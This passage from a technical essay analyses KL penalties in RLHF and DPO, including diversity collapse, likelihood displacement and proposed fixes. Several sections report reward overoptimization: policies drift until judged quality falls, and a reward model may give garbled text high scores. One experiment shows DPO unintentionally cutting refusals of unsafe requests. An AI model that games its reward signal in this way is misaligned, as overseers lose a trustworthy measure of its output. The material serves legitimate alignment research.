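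The newer results may not apply to every kind of RLHF. InstructGPT was trained with on-policy sampling and a KL penalty, but its reward came from a learned model, and it still got worse at reading and translation. For a run like that, the penalty is a reasonable defence against gibberish, but protecting other skills requires separate benchmarks and probably some training on older data. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat Chen and colleagues' comparison of β = 0 and β = 0.05 with a learned reward model, measuring both fluency and forgetting.

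## Checking what happens to diversity

A policy can write fluent text and keep its old skills while giving almost the same reply every time. Policies trained with the KL penalty often lose much of their variety, even though the penalty includes an entropy bonus that should discourage this. In at least two experiments, a larger β reduced variety further.

### What to measure

A model that always gives the same summary of a given Reddit post has no variety within a prompt, even though its summaries differ from post to post. If a model uses the same stock phrases in everything it writes, it lacks variety across prompts, which is visible only when comparing replies to different prompts.

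A model can vary its wording without covering a range of viewpoints. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the answers, and three other policies get 20%, 15% and 10%. A model that always recommends a higher minimum wage leaves out the views of the other 45% of respondents. The direct check is to sample many answers from the model and compare each policy's share with its share in the survey.

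Researchers mostly measure the first two kinds of variety the way Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues did in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Kirk's team sampled 16 replies to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. To measure variety within a prompt, they scored each set of 16 replies and averaged the 500 scores. For variety across prompts, they took one reply to each prompt and scored those 500 replies as a single set.

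Each set of replies received three diversity scores. The first is the number of distinct runs of one to five words, relative to the number expected by chance. The second is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of vectors, each representing the meaning of one reply. The third uses a classifier to find pairs of sentences that contradict or imply each other. It rises with contradictions and falls with implications.

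When a program can check the answers, it is also useful to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that always tries the same method gains little from extra attempts.

### What Kirk and colleagues found

Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts, then trained it further using PPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) toward the fine-tuned model. RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, but made no clear difference to how often they contradicted each other. Variety across summaries of different posts fell much less. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model kept about as much variety across posts as the fine-tuned model, so the reward model alone doesn't explain that smaller drop.

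They repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models. These are the results for its 6.7-billion-parameter version:

| Measure | Within a prompt, SFT | Within a prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct runs of words | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Difference in meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

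Kirk and colleagues' well-known result is about summaries. Their RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as before RLHF. Some smaller OPT models did lose variety across prompts. Early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures they used suit short outputs.

They also tried penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, expecting that a policy held closer to the more varied fine-tuned model might also stay more varied. Instead, larger coefficients made the outputs for a single prompt less varied, and generally lowered quality too.

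The drop in diversity at larger β more likely comes from the training than from the objective. As β grows, the objective's target approaches the reference, so a policy that reached its target would regain the reference's variety. Kirk and colleagues' PPO code rescales the learning signal in each batch to a standard size, so when a large penalty leaves little to gain, the rescaling may amplify noise in the KL estimate. This explanation is a guess, and they did not look for the cause.

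Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report a similarly surprising result in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. The sentiment of summaries varied less across a dataset when the penalty was stronger. The variance was 0.210 for the fine-tuned reference, 0.184 after PPO with β = 0.05, and 0.073 with β = 0.2. They attribute the drop to the penalty suppressing emotional words, but it is hard to see why a pull toward a more emotional model would do that. The paper's figures also need caution, because it reports that a weaker penalty on emotional words reduced the loss of variance by 18%, while its variances imply about 42%.

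### Where newer models lose their variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each stage of its training. They compared 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, with 16 samples per prompt. The Think models learned from reasoning traces written by two other models, and the Instruct models from a broader mixture. The RL-Zero models went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. The table shows how much the outputs' diversity in meaning changed, as a percentage of the pretrained model's score.

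| Training route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The reinforcement learning used automatic checks and no KL penalty, yet it removed little variety on average. Most of the loss happened before reinforcement learning, so a penalty toward the Think model's fine-tuned checkpoint could have preserved only the 38% of variety left after fine-tuning. But some losses were large. On grade-school mathematics, the Instruct model's variety fell during reinforcement learning by 37% of the pretrained model's level.

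The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about diversity. On story prompts, the Think model's wording became more varied, with its score for distinct runs of words rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories became more alike in meaning, with their difference score falling from 0.54 to 0.20. A language-model judge still preferred its stories to the pretrained model's over 97% of the time. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, the difference in meaning between its answers fell by 78%. Its answers still often contradicted each other, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions were real differences of opinion or incoherence.

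Some of the lost diversity is harmless because it came from wrong answers. When the researchers compared only correct replies, 83% of the drop remained on instructions with checkable requirements, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

Long training can also make a model's outputs less diverse after it has stopped improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between the 5th and 20th epochs, average Pass@1 on two harder test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They argue that a problem solved once in eight tries is already almost certain to be solved in 256, so further training on it can't raise Pass@256 but still concentrates the policy. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight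 tries, Pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

### When collapse is the right answer to the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a policy with little variety is often exactly what the penalized objective specifies. Divide the target's probability for one reply by its probability for another. The normalizing constant cancels, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

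The last term produces the earlier factor of $e^{100}$ for a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001. A reward model rarely gives two good replies the same score, so with a β this small, the target puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring replies.

Their 100-token toy policy shows what happens at other values. One group of tokens earns 0.75 and has a log reference probability of about −4.05. Another earns 1.0 but has a log reference probability of about −5.95. These numbers give the switching point mentioned earlier:

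$$\beta = \frac{1.0-0.75}{-4.05-(-5.95)} = \frac{0.25}{1.90} \approx 0.132$$

| β | Probability of a better token, relative to a more familiar one |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.132 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 11 billion |

Both groups remain common only over a limited range of β. If β rises far above 0.132, the target approaches the reference, where the familiar tokens are 6.7 times more likely, so the groups don't stay balanced. Tokens with low rewards also regain probability.

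If two replies earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. This holds at any β, because β only scales the effect of a difference in reward. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.30 and by a rare one with probability 0.003. If both methods earn the same reward, the common one is still 100 times as likely as the rare one under the optimal policy.

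This limits discovery but does not cause a collapse. If right-or-wrong rewards eliminate the wrong answers in this example, the rare method rises from 0.3% to about 1%, and the chance of seeing it in 100 samples rises from 26% to 63%. A policy that reached its target on every problem could not have a lower Pass@256 than its reference. The decline that Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured must therefore come from how training proceeds. The same is true of the collapse in GX-Chen and colleagues' test, where a model rewarded equally for answering 1 or 2 settled on one.

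Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a likely mechanism. In a simplified policy that follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the log odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ change at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j$$

where $A$ is an outcome's reward minus the average reward. Say two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers have $A$ = 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.06 − 0.03, and the commoner answer pulls further ahead although neither is better.

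The drift slows as wrong answers disappear, because $A$ approaches zero. A KL penalty adds its own term to the gradient, and the penalized optimum keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded answers. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far when they call collapse inevitable even with a KL penalty. Their analysis does show that training can move toward collapse well before a weak penalty has much effect.

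### Why the usual rule about forward and reverse KL misleads

Textbooks often say that reverse KL seeks modes (peaks in a distribution) and forward KL covers them. This describes what happens when the distribution being fitted is too simple to match the target. If a single bell curve is fitted to a target with two separate peaks, minimizing the reverse KL puts it on one peak, while minimizing the forward KL stretches it over both. A distribution flexible enough to have two peaks can match the target exactly, and then both KLs are zero.

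GX-Chen and colleagues give a further reason not to apply the rule to RLHF penalties. The rule is about the distance to the target, but the penalty measures the distance to the reference. Replacing a reverse KL penalty with a forward one changes the target from the reward-tilted reference to $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$. They prove that the resulting gradient is not that of a forward KL to any fixed target. Both penalties can have targets with several peaks, depending on β, and both keep the reference's odds between equally rewarded replies.

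The choice of KL direction still affects how much the target distribution lowers the probability of slightly worse replies. Suppose the reference model gives two replies a probability of 50% each, their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and β = 0.001. Under a reverse KL penalty, the odds against the second reply are $e^{100}$ to 1. Under a forward KL penalty, they are about 200 to 1, which still reduces the second reply's probability from 50% to 0.5%.

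Some newer work supports the old rule. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model can't represent the target exactly, the reverse KL does push it toward a few highly reliable outputs. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that forward KL penalties improve both Pass@1 and Pass@k in training with automatic checks. It likens the forward KL to an "anchor dataset" of reference answers that the model keeps rehearsing, which might preserve variety regardless of the target's shape. This result is not a reason to expect variety from ordinary GRPO, whose usual penalty involves no such rehearsal because it acts like a forward KL only along text that the policy wrote.

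### Changing the target

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). The code picks a threshold τ for a good reply and finds the good reply $z$ in the batch that the reference considers most likely. It leaves rewards below τ alone and gives every other reply

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big[\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

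A good reply gets a larger bonus the less likely it is under the reference, and the bonus exactly offsets the difference in reference probability. In the toy example at β = 0.1, the tokens more likely under the reference keep their reward of 0.75 and the others get 0.75 + 0.1 × 1.90 = 0.94, so all of these tokens are equally likely under the target.

In the 1-or-2 test, many runs with MARA gave both answers about equally often. The evidence is weaker on creative questions, where a reward model scored replies from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. MARA with a reverse KL penalty scored 1.45 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.28 for a similar algorithm without the adjustment. The number of distinct replies rose only from 3.88 to 4.14, with a standard error of about 0.25 on each, and the replies differed slightly less in meaning. With a forward KL penalty, the number of distinct replies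 reached 4.62. MARA also removes the reference's protection among replies above the threshold, so if the reward model wrongly gives garbled text a high score, that text's low reference probability becomes an advantage.

Slocum and colleagues instead split the KL into its two parts and give each its own weight:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

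The target becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}e^{r/\alpha}$, and setting α = β recovers the ordinary penalty. The concern is that the ordinary penalty can exaggerate majority opinion. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry odds are 4 to 1. If the reference model favors neither answer and β = 0.1, the ordinary target raises these odds to the tenth power, so the majority's answer appears 99.9999% of the time. Setting α = 1 keeps the odds at 4 to 1.

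Slocum and colleagues call the method soft preference learning and tested it with a DPO-style loss on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. It gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the sampling temperature on all nine pairs of measures. On hard grade-school mathematics problems with 128 attempts, it beat ordinary DPO by 10%. DPO did better on easy and medium problems, where concentrating on the most likely method helps. They also found that quality falls as α approaches 1. Some disagreement between raters is error rather than opinion, so a policy that reproduces that disagreement in proportion also reproduces the errors.

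Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, look for the policy with the most entropy among those whose expected reward at least matches RLHF's. The solution is proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where λ depends on the required reward. It does not depend on the reference model, so only the reward model separates readable text from gibberish. A second version also limits the KL divergence from the reference, and its target policy has the same form as Slocum and colleagues'. On MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, both versions produced more varied replies than the RLHF baseline with each of four base models. Soft preference learning was less consistent, and on Llama 3.1 8B it produced the least varied replies of any method.

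Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling divides an outcome's reward by its frequency in the group of sampled replies. If six of eight correct replies answer 1 and two answer 2, each reply of 1 earns 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each reply of 2 earns 1/0.25 = 4, so both answers receive the same total. Without a KL penalty, the policy is stable when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good endpoints, the scaling reduced the distance to the desired distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The method needs outcomes that repeat. In a group of eight different essays, each has a frequency of 1/8, so the scaling multiplies every reward by 8, and GRPO's normalization cancels that factor.

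The earlier three-reply example, with reference probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3, shows how differently these methods behave when training reaches the target:

| Method | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 0.987 | 2.97 |
| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1.99 |
| Soft preference learning, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 2.75 |
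| MARA, β = 0.25, τ = 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.97 |
| Maximum entropy at a reward of 2.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.987 | 2.97 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.50 |

MARA and the ordinary penalty at β = 0.5 get about the same reward, but MARA puts almost no probability on the worst reply. Maximizing entropy without reducing reward changes almost nothing here because there is only one excellent reply.

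### When a larger β preserves variety

A larger β should help preserve diversity when the reference is varied, the good replies have somewhat different scores, and training gets close to its target. According to the odds equation, keeping the odds within 10 to 1 for two replies that are equally likely under the reference requires a β of at least the reward gap divided by ln 10 (about 2.3). The minimum is 0.043 for a gap of 0.1, and 0.6 for an 80–20 split of opinion, where the gap is ln 4. The second figure is 30 times the value used for InstructGPT.

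The penalty also preserves bad replies, because it has the same effect on a minority opinion and a slightly worse answer when their scores and reference probabilities are the same.

When rewards are only right or wrong, a larger β can do less for diversity, because it doesn't change the relative probabilities of correct answers in the target distribution. *AGPO* (2026) compares coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Going from 0 to 0.001 lowered average Pass@1 over five benchmarks from 43.7% to 42.5% and left Pass@256 almost unchanged, at 77.4% and 77.0%. These coefficients are tiny, so a stronger penalty might still slow the drift toward one answer. *UpSkill* (2026) uses β = 1 alongside a reward for producing distinguishable solutions. For one of its models, the penalty reduced the gain in Pass@k from 5.2 points to 4.0 and lowered Pass@1 from 61.6% to 55.0%, close to the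 untrained model's 53.4%. For another model, it prevented performance from collapsing during training.

If the reference model has already lost variety, no value of β will restore it, and better fine-tuning data may help more. Olmo 3's Instruct model was fine-tuned from the Think checkpoint, and training on data from more sources recovered a median of 40% of the variety that checkpoint had lost.

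## Direct preference optimization and its drift from the reference

Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models went through direct preference optimization (DPO) between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DPO trains the policy on preference pairs with a classification loss, so it needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. The loss is derived from the KL-penalized objective and includes β and the reference model. But the policy can still move far from the reference, because no term in the loss measures the KL on the policy's own replies.

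### From the penalized objective to a loss on pairs

The target of the penalized objective is the reference multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. *Direct Preference Optimization* solves this formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

$Z$ is impossible to compute for a real language model, but the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in rewards. Two replies to the same prompt share the same $Z$, so it cancels. In the earlier three-reply example at β = 1, the log ratio is ln(0.108/0.01) = 2.38 for the third reply and ln(0.322/0.60) = −0.62 for the first. The difference of 3.00 equals the difference in their rewards.

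The last step is to put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and make the recorded choices as probable as possible, just as one would fit a reward model. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log ratio $\ln(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, $y_w$ for the chosen reply and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

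The quantity $\beta\Delta(y)$ serves as the reward, so researchers call it the implicit reward. The paper proves that any reward function can be written in this form by adding a harmless constant for each prompt.

### What β does in the loss

In DPO, the reward margin between the chosen and rejected replies is β times the difference in their log ratios, and it determines the predicted strength of preference. If 80% of people prefer the chosen reply, the best reward margin is ln 4, or 1.39. The two log ratios should then differ by 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and by 139 nats at β = 0.01, so a smaller β leads to bigger changes on the training pairs. β has a different role in reinforcement learning, where it sets the penalty per nat on every reply the policy writes.

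The update for each pair is

$$-\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\, \sigma\big(-\beta[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big)\,\big[\nabla \ln \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The σ factor is ½ at the start of training, when both log ratios are zero, and shrinks as the margin grows. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight. In the paper's experiments, a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

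The loss and the weight depend only on the difference between the log ratios. Suppose the chosen reply's log ratio is −20 and the rejected reply's is −60. At β = 0.1 the reward margin is 0.1 × 40 = 4 and the loss is $-\ln \sigma(4)$, about 0.018. This pair is a success by the usual measures, even though the chosen reply is now $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times less likely than it was under the reference. The loss would be the same if the chosen reply had kept its probability and the rejected reply's log probability had fallen by 40 nats.

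A drop of 20 nats in the log-probability of a 200-token reply averages only 0.1 nats per token, which makes each token about 10% less likely. The drop directly frees almost no probability for other replies, because any particular reply of that length was already extremely unlikely. The concern is that the same weights produce every reply, so updates that lower this reply's probability also raise the probability of others, many of which no labeler has compared.

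### Why the margin keeps growing

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that β no longer controls the KL when preferences are unanimous. If people always prefer one reply to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite difference in rewards. The optimal policy then gives the losing reply zero probability, whatever the value of β.

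A small sample of people will often agree on which of two replies is better, even though people in general rarely do so unanimously. If 80% of people prefer a reply, three labelers will all choose it 51% of the time, and with only one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. A model flexible enough to fit each label separately can always lower the loss by widening the margin. In the example, increasing the margin from 40 to 80 nats cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003.

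RLHF could in principle have the same problem, since it uses the same labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it suffers less because developers regularize their reward models, which keeps the rewards finite and lets the KL penalty still constrain the policy. DPO lacks this accidental protection because it has no separate reward model, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

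This explains the growing margin but not the −20, because a policy could widen the margin without limit by making only the rejected reply less likely.

### Replies that no pair covers

The preference pairs also leave most of the policy undetermined. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that a DPO policy can fit the rewards of the reference model's replies almost perfectly and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

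Their construction has three replies, and the reference gives nonzero probability to only two. Suppose those two have a probability of 0.5 each, people like them equally, and β = 0.1. A policy whose implicit reward is too low by just 0.01 on both has log ratios of −0.1, so it gives each a probability of 0.452. The DPO loss is unchanged because the margin is still zero. The remaining 0.095 goes to the third reply, which has zero probability under the reference, so the KL is infinite. If the reference gave the third reply a probability of $e^{-50}$ instead, the KL would be about 4.4 nats.

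The usual claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent assumes that the implicit reward is accurate for every reply. Song and colleagues consider that unrealistic, since supervised learning guarantees accuracy only on data like the training data. They prove that DPO needs preference data covering any reply the policy might generate, whereas RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

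In RLHF, a bounded reward limits how far the policy can drift from the reference. Suppose the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R. The reference has zero KL from itself, so its penalized objective is at least −R. Any other policy's objective is at most R minus β times its KL. A policy that does at least as well as the reference on this objective therefore has a KL of at most 2R/β, which is 20 nats for R = 1 and β = 0.1. DPO has no such limit because its implicit reward is unbounded.

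Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used a toy problem to track where the lost probability went. They trained a small recurrent network to imitate three sequences of choices in a branching tree, then trained it on a single preference pair with DPO or one of two similar losses. All three losses shifted a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the training data, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Where that probability went varied between repeated DPO runs, as one would expect if many policies fit the pair equally well.

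### Why the chosen reply loses probability

If each reply had its own adjustable score, a small DPO step would always make the chosen reply more likely. The fall in the chosen reply's likelihood must therefore come from weights that replies share. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They produced it with a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, using one-token answers.

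Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained the most were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

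This happens because the network scores tokens by comparing an internal vector for the prompt with a fixed vector for each token. A DPO step moves the internal vector along the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors. For example, the tokens might lie on a single scale of agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +0.5, so the step is toward agreement. It changes the score of "Yes" by +0.5, "No" by −0.5 and "Never" by −0.75. The loss falls because the score of "No" rises relative to "Never", but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

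For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the network's internal vectors. With $h_w$ and $h_l$ as the sums of those vectors over the chosen and rejected replies, it is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l \rangle - \lVert h_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means a more similar pair. They ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by this score and trained on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen replies lost more probability when the scores were higher, and gained probability when the scores were low. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text itself, did not predict the losses.

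In one experiment, displacement made chat models refuse unsafe requests less often, although the DPO training was meant only to teach refusal. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and a judge model labeled refusals as better. Both replies were refusals for over 70% of the prompts, so most pairs resembled "No" and "Never". After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

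A falling probability isn't always a bad sign, though. Averaged over replies sampled from the reference, the log ratio equals minus the forward KL, so it must fall below zero once the policy differs from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues apply this to the chosen replies, because developers often fine-tune the reference on them first. In their experiments, win rates rose at first as the chosen replies became less likely, and fell only later. Song and colleagues think it more realistic to treat both replies in a pair as samples from the reference. They also describe a good kind of displacement, which can occur when the data compare a middling reply with a bad one. Moving further in the direction from bad to middling can shift probability past the middling reply to an excellent one that isn't in the data.

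### Overoptimization without a reward model

To test how the drift affects quality, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO (a loss with a fixed target margin) and SLiC, which stops widening the margin once it reaches a threshold. They tried seven values of β for each loss and model size, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

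For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Many runs with looser constraints peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data, then got worse while KL kept rising. The 1B model reached much higher KLs than the larger models and got worse almost immediately. With IPO, the 6.9B model showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not remove the fall in win rates.

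The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO also fits these results when the win rate replaces the gold reward. I would not conclude much from its exact shape, because a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL fits about as well.

On the same summarization task, Song and colleagues found that after one pass through the data, DPO had moved a 1.4B Pythia model 44.9 nats from its reference and a 2.8B model 69.0 nats. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the averages are at least 0.85 and 1.3 nats per token.

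### What each fix holds down

IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, changes the objective. It maximizes the probability that people prefer the policy's reply, minus β times the KL. A probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer call for an infinite margin. Let $h$ be the difference between the two log ratios. Their loss compares $h$ with 1/β when the first reply in a pair wins and with 0 when it loses. Counting each pair in both orders gives $(h - 1/\beta)^2 + h^2$, which is smallest at

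$$h = \frac{1}{2\beta}$$

At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5 nats, so training would shrink the 40-nat margin in the example. But log ratios of −20 and −25 fit the target perfectly, because IPO limits only the margin between them and not their level. Song and colleagues and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) point out that IPO's KL constraint can also fail when the data leave the policy undetermined.

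Adding a supervised loss on the chosen replies, or on samples from the reference, to the DPO loss directly penalizes a fall in their likelihood. At a weight of 0.01 per nat, the 20-nat fall in the chosen reply's log-probability would add 0.2 to the loss, over ten times the DPO loss on that pair. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate more than adding the term did.

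A likelihood term resembles a forward KL penalty, so it penalizes new behavior only lightly. If a policy moves 5% of its probability to outputs the reference never produces and keeps the reference's proportions for the rest, its forward KL is only about 0.05 nats.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the reverse KL is too weak a penalty as well. Suppose the reference writes a certain reply once in a million times and the policy writes it 1% of the time. The KL is just 0.08 nats, yet preference data sampled from the reference would contain almost no evidence about that reply. They measure how poorly the reference covers the policy's replies with a coverage coefficient, which averages $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over those replies without taking the logarithm as the KL does. Here it is 101, compared with 1 for a policy identical to the reference.

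Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one line of DPO. In the scaling used by Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, it replaces $\ln z$ in the loss with $\ln z + 2z$, where $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. To create a reward margin of 4 at β = 0.1 without changing the rejected reply's probability, DPO has to make the chosen reply about $2 \times 10^{17}$ times as likely as under the reference, while the new function requires only 19.5 times.

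The table shows how these losses treat three pairs at β = 0.1. Each loss has its own scale, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Loss | Chosen 0, rejected −40 | Chosen −20, rejected −60 | Chosen −20, rejected −25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.474 |
| IPO | 1,225 | 1,225 | 0 |
| DPO with a likelihood term (0.01 per nat lost) | 0.018 | 0.218 | 0.674 |
| Chi-squared | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.474 |

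Only the likelihood term clearly separates the first pair from the second. The chi-squared loss restrains replies that become much more likely, but $2z$ is practically zero for a reply whose log-probability has fallen by 20 nats, so the loss does practically nothing to counter the fall in the example.

Its main advantage is theoretical. Huang and colleagues prove that it can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. They also show that DPO with a likelihood term lacks this guarantee unless the set of possible policies has a convexity property that language models don't have. Wu and colleagues found that the chi-squared penalty came closer to its optimum than plain KL did, but this was in online simulations with ten possible actions and a linear reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing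 the data distribution* (2026) adds that both fixes require knowing the distribution that produced the replies, which developers using a public dataset often don't know. Its method removes that requirement, with a proof for policies that are simple tables of probabilities.

### Changing β for each pair

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but lets β vary between pairs. Its method, ε-DPO, estimates the policy at a slightly lower and a slightly higher β by mixing logits, as in decoding-time realignment. If the chosen reply's advantage over the rejected one grows steadily as β falls, the pair gets the lower value, β/(1+ε). If the advantage grows steadily as β rises, the pair gets the higher value, β/(1−ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average β over the batch becomes the starting value for the next step.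 DPO already computes logits for the policy and the reference model, so ε-DPO needs no extra passes through either.

| Benchmark and model | DPO | IPO | ε-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B | 26.8% | 20.3% | 35.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B | 40.3% | 35.6% | 46.4% |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral 7B | 16.3% | 16.2% | 17.2% |
| Arena-Hard, Llama 3 8B | 32.6% | 30.5% | 36.7% |

Arena-Hard also uses a language model as judge, and the AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. Lee and colleagues took the DPO and IPO results from another paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap. IPO's tighter control of the margin did not help it here. SimPO, a variant with no reference model, also beat DPO, reaching 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama. These scores are weak evidence of whether a policy has stayed near its reference.

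ε-DPO doesn't bound the drift either, since β can fall throughout training. Lee and colleagues did plot win rate against KL, for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma trained on human dialogue preferences at β values of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. It also did better at a given KL than two methods that keep updating the reference during training.

### Sampling from the policy again

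The most direct remedy is to add the KL penalty that DPO leaves out. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) trains on the usual pairs, but at each step it also samples replies from the current policy and uses them to penalize the policy's reverse KL from the reference. The penalty's gradient multiplies $\nabla \ln \pi$ by the log ratio, as $k_1$ in the reward does. The sampled replies don't have to be labeled or scored by a reward model.

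| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

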